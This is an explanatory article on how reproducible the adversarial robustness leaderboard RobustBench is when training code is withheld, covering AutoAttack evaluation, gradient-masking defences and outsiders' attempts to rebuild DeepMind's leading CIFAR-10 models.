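# Reproducibility of adversarial robustness leaderboards when training code is withheld

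## What does a robustness leaderboard score, and what can be released with an entry?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model stays correct when someone alters its inputs slightly to cause an error. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The main public ranking of such classifiers is RobustBench, a website and software library that academic researchers set up in 2020 to track "the real progress in adversarial robustness". Each row of the ranking pairs a score with a paper. The score is for one trained network, while the paper describes a method of training networks, and someone can check the score without learning much about the method.

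### The score

Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016, *Wide Residual Networks*). One percentage point of accuracy on the full test set is therefore 100 images.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, define an attack on such an image as follows. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, and $f(x)_c$ the score that the classifier $f$ gives to class $c$; the prediction is the class with the highest score. A successful adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ for which

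$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta\in\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the rules allow. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, $\Delta$ holds every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is its largest single entry, so the limit applies to each number in the image separately. A pixel consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each of them up or down by at most 8. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may do this to all 3,072 numbers in the image at once, and knows everything about the model, including its weights.

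Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$. A single $\delta$ that causes a misclassification shows that an image is not robust, but showing that it is robust requires ruling out every such $\delta$. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which search for a perturbation that causes a misclassification, and count the images for which the search finds none. Because an attack can miss such a perturbation, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, and RobustBench does not rank by it.

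How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured the same CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 50.0% with a 7-step attack and 45.8% with 20 steps of that attack. The gap was much larger for a defence by Xiao and colleagues, which had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. The leaderboard's standard test lowered that figure to 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues used 30 restarts instead of one for part of the test.

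That standard test is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that nobody has to tune anything for a particular model. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD-CE repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of how wrong a classifier's output is), starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls.
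2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that stays the same if someone rescales the network's raw outputs.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into another class.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all, and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

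RobustBench runs the four attacks in this order, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Using different attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. If a network's raw outputs are very large, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, leaving APGD-CE with no direction to follow. A model by Pang and colleagues had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

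AutoAttack needs the network and its weights. It makes no use of how anyone arrived at those weights.

### The training behind it

The best entries on the leaderboard have mostly come from variants of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs perturbed so as to maximise its loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

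Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that images and labels come from, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it, $\mathcal{S}$ for the allowed perturbations (the $\Delta$ above), and $L$ for the loss. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each image, find the permitted change that makes the loss largest, then adjust the weights so that this worst-case loss is small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

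$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 under a limit of 8.

The other common objective is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. In the notation of Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, it is

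$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell_{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term, an ordinary loss $\ell$, is small when the model labels unaltered images correctly. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\ell_{KL}$, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is small when the model's output changes little under attack. The second term does not use the label $y$, so unlabeled images can contribute to it. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much ordinary accuracy to give up for stability. With a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The description "trained with TRADES" therefore omits a setting that strongly affects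 both accuracies.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which runs each batch of images forward and backward through the network once. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower.

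The networks are also large. Most entries use a WideResNet, Zagoruyko and Komodakis's shallower and wider version of a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. WideResNet-28-10 (WRN-28-10) has 28 convolutional layers, blocks 10 times as wide as in the original design, and 36.5 million parameters. With ordinary training, it gets about 4% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong. WRN-70-16 has 266 million parameters and, by Debenedetti and colleagues' count, needs 77.6 billion operations per forward pass, compared with 10.5 billion for WRN-28-10. The factors for network size and attack steps multiply, so one adversarial pass through the training set with WRN-70-16 and ten attack steps takes roughly 80 times as much computation as an ordinary pass with WRN-28-10.

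Robust accuracy has risen with this spending, though not only because of it. Debenedetti and colleagues report that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 71% by 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* index page, which reproduces the project's list of downloadable models as of 2025, lists a WRN-94-16 first, at 73.71%.

### What authors can release, and what each release allows

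A group that submits a model has several things it could publish:

- the paper, which describes the method and reports the score;
- the checkpoint, the file of trained weights;
- evaluation code, meaning the definition of the architecture, any preparation of the input, and the script that runs the attacks;
- training code;
- settings, such as $\beta$, the number of attack steps, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the random seeds, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep;
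- training data, including any extra data, i.e. images beyond the benchmark's own training set, whether collected or generated;
- logs of the training runs, ideally including the runs that the authors did not submit.

The training pipeline consists of the training code, the data and the settings, including the checkpoint rule, which is easy to overlook. Debenedetti and colleagues describe theirs, which nobody could work out from the weights. They attacked each model during training with 40 steps of PGD on a subset of the test images and used the result to decide when to stop.

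RobustBench requires the paper and, for a verified entry, the checkpoint. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend releasing the full source code as well as the exact model behind the published numbers, partly because an eight-page conference paper often has no room for every detail of a defence. They regard the source code as "the definitive reference for the algorithm".

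Which of these items are public determines which of three checks an outsider can carry out.

| Check | What the outsider does | What it needs | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-evaluation | Scores the existing checkpoint again | Checkpoint, evaluation code | "This model scores X" |
| Retraining | Runs the authors' own pipeline to produce a new checkpoint | Training code, settings, data, evaluation code | "This method produces models that score X", with the method as the authors coded it |
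| Reimplementation | Writes a new pipeline from the paper and any partial code | Paper, data, evaluation code | "This method produces models that score X", with the method as the authors described it |

Suppose a group submits a WRN-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 64.0%. The paper describes TRADES with a new penalty term and a million generated images, which the group has put online. The group also releases the checkpoint and the code to run it, but no training code. It ran its pipeline five times, got 62.6%, 62.9%, 63.0%, 63.2% and 64.0%, and submitted the 64.0% model. The paper does not mention the other four runs.

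Re-evaluating the listed model takes a few lines of code. The RobustBench library loads it and runs AutoAttack, which gives a robust accuracy of 64.0%. The claim about the model is therefore true, at least as an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Even a perfect evaluation cannot detect the four other runs, because they left no trace in the model's weights.

Retraining would reveal them, or at least their effect. An outsider who ran the full pipeline several times would probably get results around 63.1%, the average of the five, and conclude that the method usually produces models about a point worse than the one on the leaderboard. But the authors did not release the training code, so no outsider can do this.

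The remaining option is reimplementation. A second group writes its own version from the paper, guesses the learning-rate schedule, and reaches 61.0%, three points below the reported score. About one of those points comes from the authors' choice of their best run. The rest could come from a wrong guess, a bug in the new code, or an ingredient that the paper left out, and without the original code the second group has no good way to tell these apart. Training logs would help a little by showing when the two runs diverge. A score of 63% would have been more informative than this failure. It would also have been better evidence for the method than retraining can give, because it would have shown that the paper's description is sufficient and that the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code.

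Reimplementation also takes much more work. Carlini and colleagues mention that the researchers who analysed the defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference spent five times longer reimplementing them than testing the reimplementations.

Published evaluations do not always separate the checks. Croce and Hein evaluated 49 models, using the original checkpoints where they could get them and otherwise retraining from the authors' code. Several other authors did not reply or could supply neither checkpoints nor code. A drop from the published score mainly reflects a stronger attack when the checkpoint is original, but when the model was retrained, it also reflects the difference between two training runs. I don't expect this to matter for drops of 30 points, but it could for drops of two or three.

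Readers often care about a narrower claim, that a particular method improves robustness. Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to identify "the most successful ideas in training robust models", and an idea is usually one part of a pipeline. In the invented entry, the idea is the penalty term. It may add two points, or it may add nothing and the generated images may account for the whole improvement. Finding out requires training with and without the penalty while holding everything else fixed, which takes a working pipeline and at least two expensive training runs.

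## What does RobustBench check before it ranks a model?

In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues require three things of a new entry. The model must satisfy a few technical restrictions, a public paper or preprint must describe the technique behind the result, and the authors must share the checkpoint, though "not necessarily publicly". RobustBench does not require the training code, settings or data, or the results of unsubmitted runs.

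### The conditions for entry

The technical restrictions concern how a trained network turns an image into a prediction. They are meant to exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust.

- **The gradients must in general not be zero.** Some defences round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow, even where a slightly larger change would fool the network.
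- **The same image must always give the same output.** Random components make the gradients noisy. Attackers usually respond by averaging over many runs, but Croce and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. The definition of robust accuracy also changes if a network can get an image right on one run and wrong on the next.
- **The network may not run an optimisation loop for each input.** Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the artificial image that best matches the one it received and classifies that instead. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

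Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard, and they plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. None of the restrictions limits training methods.

The current instructions are much the same. Croce and colleagues' README for version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench library, which lists models from as late as 2024, repeats the restrictions and describes two ways to submit. In a public submission, the checkpoint is added to the Model Zoo, the project's collection of downloadable models. In a private one, the authors email the checkpoint to the maintainers, who publish the score but keep the weights private. The README also includes a sample entry with twelve fields: the paper's link, title, authors and venue, the dataset, the architecture, the perturbation limit, the number of forward passes, whether the authors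 used additional data, and three accuracies (ordinary accuracy, the robust accuracy reported in the original paper, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack). There is no field for training code, so the policy on training code appears not to have changed since 2021.

When a submission is private, outsiders can check it only by reimplementing it, unless the authors have published their pipeline. Outsiders have to trust the maintainers for the score itself.

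Croce and colleagues temporarily list a model without a checkpoint if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves. They mark such entries as "unverified" and reserve the right to remove them if the checkpoint never arrives. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had no entries with that label in April 2026.

### What the maintainers rerun

Once the maintainers have a checkpoint, they re-evaluate it by running AutoAttack on their own research groups' GPU servers. They do this "to verify the reproducibility of the results", and by results they mean scores.

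Re-evaluating a model gives almost the same score each time. AutoAttack uses random starting points, and its Square Attack component tries random changes, so Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four models. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the average robust accuracy was 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or less than two images out of 10,000. Each run took 11.8 hours on a single V100 GPU. Software versions made a larger difference on ImageNet, a collection of bigger photographs, changing the same model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 points, so the maintainers fixed the versions. If someone downloads a CIFAR-10 checkpoint today and gets a score half a point away from the listed one, chance is a very unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the file, the image preparation or the attack was different.

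An independent run also replaces whatever test the authors chose. The README's sample record, for a 2020 paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter, lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack result of 53.42%. A weaker attack can produce a gap like this without anyone acting in bad faith.

### When AutoAttack is too weak

The maintainers' test can also be too weak, as they learned from Xiao and colleagues' defence, which fell from 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack. The defence uses the k-winners-take-all activation function, which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can abruptly change which values are kept, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a small step.

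AutoAttack's first three attacks, which all use gradients, left robust accuracy above 28.5%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, then lowered it by more than 10 points. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, so such a large drop suggests that the gradients are misleading and that the remaining score is still too high. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with the 30 restarts of Square Attack that led to the figure of 7.40%. The defence's true robust accuracy may be lower still. In its note on the entry, RobustBench mentions an adaptive attack (one designed for a particular defence) that left 0.16% on a different network.

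In response to the episode, the maintainers made AutoAttack print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, that means more than 20 images. The leaderboard then marks the entry's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable.

This correction did not require knowing how Xiao and colleagues had trained the network. Access to a checkpoint is therefore a strong safeguard against scores inflated by weak attacks.

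The warning misses some cases. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took networks that other groups had trained and added an operator at the activation functions that flattens small variations of each feature around its average. They reported that this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench does not flag the modified model. But where the operator flattens a feature, it also removes that feature's gradient. A standard way for an attacker to get around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. With BPDA, the APGD attacks lowered the modified model's accuracy to 68.94%, about two points below that of the original network.

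The same thing happened to two other networks. With the operator, a WRN-94-16 on CIFAR-10 scored 1.6 points above the original under AutoAttack, but 0.6 points below it after the BPDA attack. According to RobustBench, the network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, went from 2.1 points above the original to 0.4 points below it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the operator, because nobody designed an attack for the unmodified networks. I doubt this matters much, at least on CIFAR-100, where a newer attack, MALT, lowered the original network's score by only 0.01 points.

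In this unusual case, checkpoints were enough to test an idea as well as a score. The operator is added to a network after training, and both versions can be downloaded, so an outsider can compare them without training anything. For an idea that changes the training itself, such as a new penalty term in the loss, the leaderboard usually has no matching checkpoint trained without it.

A public checkpoint can also help test other entries. Kang and colleagues built a model on top of one by Rebuffi and colleagues, and it reached 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for the original. Perturbations computed on Rebuffi and colleagues' network, together with AutoAttack, lowered the robust accuracy of Kang and colleagues' model to 64.20%. The leaderboard flags Kang and colleagues' entry.

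### Relying on volunteers

RobustML, an earlier site, collected authors' claims about their defences and other people's attempts to break them, but ran no attacks of its own. Croce and colleagues call it a valuable contribution, but say that outside evaluations came in too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the state of the art. An adaptive attack needs an expert's time for each new defence, whereas AutoAttack mostly needs GPU time. Two competitions at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in 2017 and 2018, had deadlines, so they could only compare the defences available at the time.

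Every verified entry on RobustBench gets the same automatic test, AutoAttack, and anyone with a stronger attack can submit a lower accuracy figure. The leaderboard ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has reached, and lists AutoAttack accuracy in a separate column.

Of the 98 robust models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, 82 have the same figure in both columns, which means no listed evaluation found a lower accuracy than the automatic test did. In twelve of the other 16 rows, the lower figure comes from the authors' own, more thorough evaluation, and the difference is never more than 0.4 points. In the remaining four, another attack lowered the score by between 2 and 11 points. These are the two models with the MeanSparse operator, Kang and colleagues' model, and Xiao and colleagues' model. Outsiders may have tested more models, since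 the column doesn't record attacks that do no better than AutoAttack. The leaderboard flags two of the four models whose scores fell to another attack. For 31 models, mostly old ones near the bottom, the flag column contains only "unknown".

Serious corrections are rare, but they matter a lot near the top of the leaderboard. If RobustBench ranked models by AutoAttack alone, Kang and colleagues' model would be fifth instead of sixteenth. All four corrected models have unusual architectural features, and AutoAttack looks much more dependable on conventional networks.

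### The leaderboard in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's models with ordinary classifiers and in doing so took stock of the leaderboard as of July 2026. It held 186 robust models on four tracks:

- 98 on the main CIFAR-10 track, up from 63 when Croce and colleagues wrote their paper;
- 20 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit, which restricts the overall size of a change instead of its largest entry;
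- 38 on CIFAR-100;
- 30 on ImageNet.

The leaderboard is still online, but Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on any track. The models on the main track date from 2018 to 2024.

Bunzel names the MeanSparse version of WRN-94-16 as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it second, at 73.10%, behind the unmodified network. The table below lists the top ten models in April 2026, and its last two columns show what the leaderboard records about training data.

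| Rank | Model | AutoAttack | Best known | "Extra data" | Generated images, from the entry's note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% | No | 300 million |
| 2 | Rank 1's network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Yes | Not mentioned |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | 71.59% | No | 300 million |
| 4 | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% | No | 50 million |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 70.69% | No | 50 million |
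| 6 | ResNet-152 and WRN-70-16 combined | 70.08% | 69.71% | Yes | 50 million |
| 7 | Rank 4's network with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% | Yes | Not mentioned |
| 8 | ResNet-152, WRN-70-16 and a mixing network | 68.06% | 68.06% | Yes | 50 million |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 67.73% | 67.73% | No | 20 million |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.31% | No | 20 million |

Croce and colleagues include all ten models in the Model Zoo, so the weights are public and anyone with a suitable GPU can re-evaluate them. The Model Zoo has 75 of the 98 models in the full CIFAR-10 track. According to the README, the maintainers have not yet added the others or their authors do not want them there. A model missing from the Model Zoo may still have public weights. For example, the network by Mądry and colleagues is not included, but researchers have used its public checkpoint for years to test new attacks.

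It is harder to establish whether training code is available, because neither the leaderboard nor the Model Zoo has a column for it. Amini and colleagues link to public code, but their method starts from a trained network, and the code turns the first-ranked model into the second-ranked one. Training the first-ranked model requires the pipeline that Bartoldson and colleagues used. To find out which of the other eight entries come with training code, a reader has to check the six papers behind them.

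The table's information about training also needs to be read with care. The "extra data" column seems to count only collected images, since models whose only additional images are generated have a "no". By that convention, ranks 2 and 7 should also have a "no", because they are the networks from ranks 1 and 4 with an operator added after training. This is probably a harmless mistake, since the notes name the original networks. But under the README's instructions, submitters fill in such fields by hand, and running AutoAttack on the weights would never reveal a mistake in those fields.

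The convention can also mislead readers. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the models on the main track use additional data, which matches the 26 with a "yes" in the column. Another 22 have a "no" and a note about generated images. With both groups included, 48 of the 98 models used extra data.

### What "fully reproducible" refers to

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness evaluation that also introduces a testing tool, grades nine sources on reproducibility. It gives RobustBench the highest of three grades, "fully reproducible", which it defines as having released code, data and configurations.

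The grade "fully reproducible" is a fair description of the benchmark. The evaluation code is public under a permissive licence, the test images are public, AutoAttack's settings are fixed, and repeated runs agree almost exactly. The grade applies to re-evaluating models, which outsiders can do only when the weights are public. It does not mean that other people could retrain the ranked models, because a model can enter the leaderboard even if its authors have released no training code, data or configurations.

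Elsewhere in the survey, Talluri lists eight assumptions as widely relied on but never validated, including the assumption that leaderboard checkpoints match the published code. Talluri rates the risk as low to medium and warns that a mismatch could pass unnoticed into later comparisons. I wouldn't put much weight on either the grade or the risk rating, since the survey gives wrong scores for at least three of the ten RobustBench models it tests. For example, it gives 71.07% for a model by Pang and colleagues, while the leaderboard has 63.35%.

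This is still an assumption, however, and the maintainers cannot test it by running AutoAttack on the weights. Retraining the model is a better test, but it is indirect. An outsider can only check whether the new score is close enough to the old one, and how close is enough depends on how much scores vary from run to run.

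## What happened when outsiders tried to rebuild leading entries?

The best-documented attempts involve networks from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These networks led the CIFAR-10 track from late 2020 until early 2023. One group reimplemented DeepMind's training but fell 3.66 percentage points short and could not find the cause. Another group started from a volunteer's reimplementation and took over first place.

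### What DeepMind released, and when

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (October 2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues described more than 150 networks they had trained to find out which choices improve robustness. They combined larger networks, the SiLU (or Swish) activation function, and weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the weights instead of their final values. This raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.53% to 65.88% with extra data, and from 53.74% to 57.20% without it. They attributed the improvement to "an accumulation of small factors", so an outsider who misses one of those factors will probably get a lower score.

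DeepMind's first release, *Adversarial Robustness*, contained nine checkpoints, architecture definitions and an evaluation script. The checkpoints were provided for two software frameworks, JAX (which DeepMind had used) and the more common PyTorch. Outsiders could re-evaluate the networks but not retrain them.

In March 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues) reached 66.56% with collected images and 64.20% without them. The second figure depended partly on a million images generated by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. DeepMind published new checkpoints and the million generated images, but still no training code.

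Rade (2021) then published an unofficial training pipeline for both papers in *PyTorch Implementation of Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Rade warned users to expect robust accuracy about 0.5 percentage points below the figures in the 2020 paper, because DeepMind's extra data was not public.

That data came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. Researchers pick out images that resemble CIFAR-10's classes and label them with an ordinary classifier, a step called pseudo-labelling. Carmon and colleagues had published 500,000 images prepared this way. Gowal, Qin and colleagues used these for their baseline but made their own selection for their best networks, and they report that how the images are extracted can have a significant impact. Rade's users had only the selection published by Carmon and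 colleagues.

Half a point is a small shortfall. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same small network ten times with extra data, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. They also trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on a validation set. At that level of noise, picking the better of two would raise a published score by up to about 0.14 points on average.

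DeepMind eventually released its own training code. Gowal's *Added jaxline pipeline to train adversarially robust models* added 5,229 lines across 36 files, including "a training pipeline that reproduces results from both publications". The date was probably early July 2021, judging by the sequential numbers Google gives its internal code changes. This change is number 383399487, one that dinord (2021) merged on 29 July is number 386888057, and Google was then using roughly 150,000 numbers a day. If that estimate is right, the code came about nine months after the first paper and four months after the second.

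Even with the code behind the 65.88% network, outsiders could not train it on the same data, which included images DeepMind had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. The creators of that collection had withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures, and Gowal wrote that DeepMind could not share its selection until someone had checked every image by hand. Gowal suggested using the generated images instead and offered to help people who got in touch. The notice still appears in a later version of the instructions, copied in *deepmind adversarial robustness*, which lists networks from a third DeepMind paper.

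The third paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), reached 66.10% using 100 million generated images instead of collected ones. The later instructions link to only one million of these, so anyone retraining the network would have to generate the rest. This is feasible because the generator's weights are public, but the new images would not be identical to the originals.

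### A rebuild that fell short

In December 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues published the most detailed account of a failed rebuild. Three of the six researchers had also co-written the RobustBench paper. They mainly wanted to measure how robust accuracy grows with computation, and they trained 320 networks in more than 10,000 GPU hours to do so.

In one configuration, Debenedetti and colleagues copied a network from Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues. They trained a WRN-70-16 with TRADES, ten attack steps, weight averaging and the million public generated images for 400 epochs (each epoch covers as many images as CIFAR-10's training set holds). Their robust accuracy was 59.92%, compared with the published 63.58%.

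Debenedetti and colleagues had written their pipeline from scratch on top of timm, a PyTorch library of image models. They worked from the papers' descriptions, read the released code, and followed Rade's suggestions. One suggestion was not to update the running averages in batch normalisation layers while the attack is still searching for a perturbation. These layers rescale their inputs and keep running averages of the inputs' mean and variance for later use. The team then double-checked their code, architectures and settings "without any luck in exactly matching the results".

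The outsiders conclude that the leading methods may be brittle, meaning that small changes to the training setup lower the score, but accept that an exact reproduction may be possible. They recommend checking that a recipe tolerates such changes before devoting more computation to it.

The people who did this reimplementation could read the original code, since DeepMind's pipeline and generated images had been public for more than two years. The case therefore shows that a rebuild can fall several points short even when code is available, but we can't tell from it how much worse the result would have been without any. Debenedetti and colleagues do not report running DeepMind's own pipeline, which would have been the most informative next step. A result near 63.6% would have shown that the problem was in their version, while a result near 60% would have cast doubt on the published figure.

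Without that run, there are several possible explanations.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their result could reflect bad luck. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten identical WRN-28-10 networks without added data and found a standard deviation of 0.39 points. If the larger network varies by the same amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, and the 3.66-point gap is more than six times that. DeepMind kept the better of two networks, which would explain perhaps another 0.2 points.

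The two groups also tested their models differently, but the differences should have narrowed the gap. DeepMind reported the lower of two results, one from AutoAttack and one from AutoAttack combined with another attack. Debenedetti and colleagues used only AutoAttack, and they used test images to decide when to stop training.

Even the best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%, below the 60.73% that Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues reported for the much smaller WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images. This looks like a problem with the whole pipeline rather than one unlucky run.

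Two DeepMind papers give different training lengths for the network that Debenedetti and colleagues copied, so one may be misreported. For training with added data, Rebuffi and colleagues list 800 epochs, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues list 400. Both papers report a WRN-70-16 with 86.94% ordinary accuracy and 63.58% robust accuracy, so it is almost certainly the same network. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, which is half as long as DeepMind did if the 800 figure is correct.

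This probably explains only part of the gap. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) doubled both the epochs (from 400 to 800) and the batch size for a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images, and gained 0.6 points. They also list an earlier result by Pang and colleagues, who reached 63.74% using a related method with a WRN-70-16, a million generated images and 400 epochs. That is slightly higher than DeepMind's figure, so 400 epochs can be enough.

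The rebuild may have contained a mistake. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the copied setup as using the GELU activation function, but Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues used SiLU. The confusion may have arisen because the article that DeepMind cites for SiLU is titled *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. The two functions have similar shapes, and it is unclear how much the substitution affected robustness. However, Gowal, Qin and colleagues found that SiLU worked best and that other smooth functions do not necessarily improve robustness. The rebuild may also have a bug that nobody has found, which would be consistent with all 320 networks scoring low.

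Chance is by far the weakest of these explanations. The others are hard to separate without running the two pipelines side by side.

### What 3.66 points are worth in computation

Debenedetti and colleagues sorted their training runs into 19 bins by amount of computation, took the best network in each bin, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used in training. The curve can express the gap as a difference in computation. Let $F_1$ be the amount that yields 59.92% and $F_2$ the amount that yields 63.58%. Dividing one equation by the other removes the constant:

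$$\frac{63.58}{59.92} = \left(\frac{F_2}{F_1}\right)^{0.01} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{F_2}{F_1} = 1.0611^{100} \approx 380 .$$

By this law, making up for whatever went missing in the rebuild would take about 380 times as much computation.

The 380-fold figure is very rough. An exponent published as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 before rounding, which would put the increase between about 50-fold and 140,000-fold. The fit is also loose ($R^2$ = 0.76), and a 380-fold increase is larger than the two orders of magnitude the runs cover.

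Results from a different pipeline suggest that closing the gap takes far less computation. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images for different lengths of time. Going from 400 to 2,400 epochs, six times the computation, raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. That gain of 3.62 points is almost exactly the size of the gap. Under the law, the gain would have been little more than one point. Some of the difference may come from the larger supply of generated images, since longer training lets the network see more of them. Even so, the law seems to describe Debenedetti and colleagues' pipeline better than adversarial training in general.

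An unexplained loss of 3.66 points can distort a measured growth rate, which weakens the basis for their main conclusion that scaling up computation is not enough, but that conclusion has other support. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) also fitted more elaborate laws that account for the quality of the generated images. These laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is roughly how well people did on the attacked images in a small test. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, several hundred million times as many as they used for their best network.

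### Rebuilds that worked

If DeepMind's recipe were brittle, changing it should have lowered other groups' scores. Wang and colleagues used Rade's PyTorch code instead of DeepMind's JAX code, replaced the generated images with ones from EDM, a newer diffusion model, and used different batch sizes.

Their baseline is close to a direct check. They trained a WRN-28-10 without generated images, for 400 epochs and with a batch size of 512, as Rebuffi and colleagues had done. Its robust accuracy was 54.37%, compared with an average of 54.44% for DeepMind's ten runs. Some settings may have differed slightly, but the difference in accuracy is well within the variation between runs.

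With a million EDM images and 400 epochs, their WRN-70-16 reached 65.54%, about two points above the DeepMind network that Debenedetti and colleagues could not match. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 70.69%, which put it first on RobustBench. They also trained the WRN-28-10 five times with a million images and averaged 63.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the good results were not due to lucky runs.

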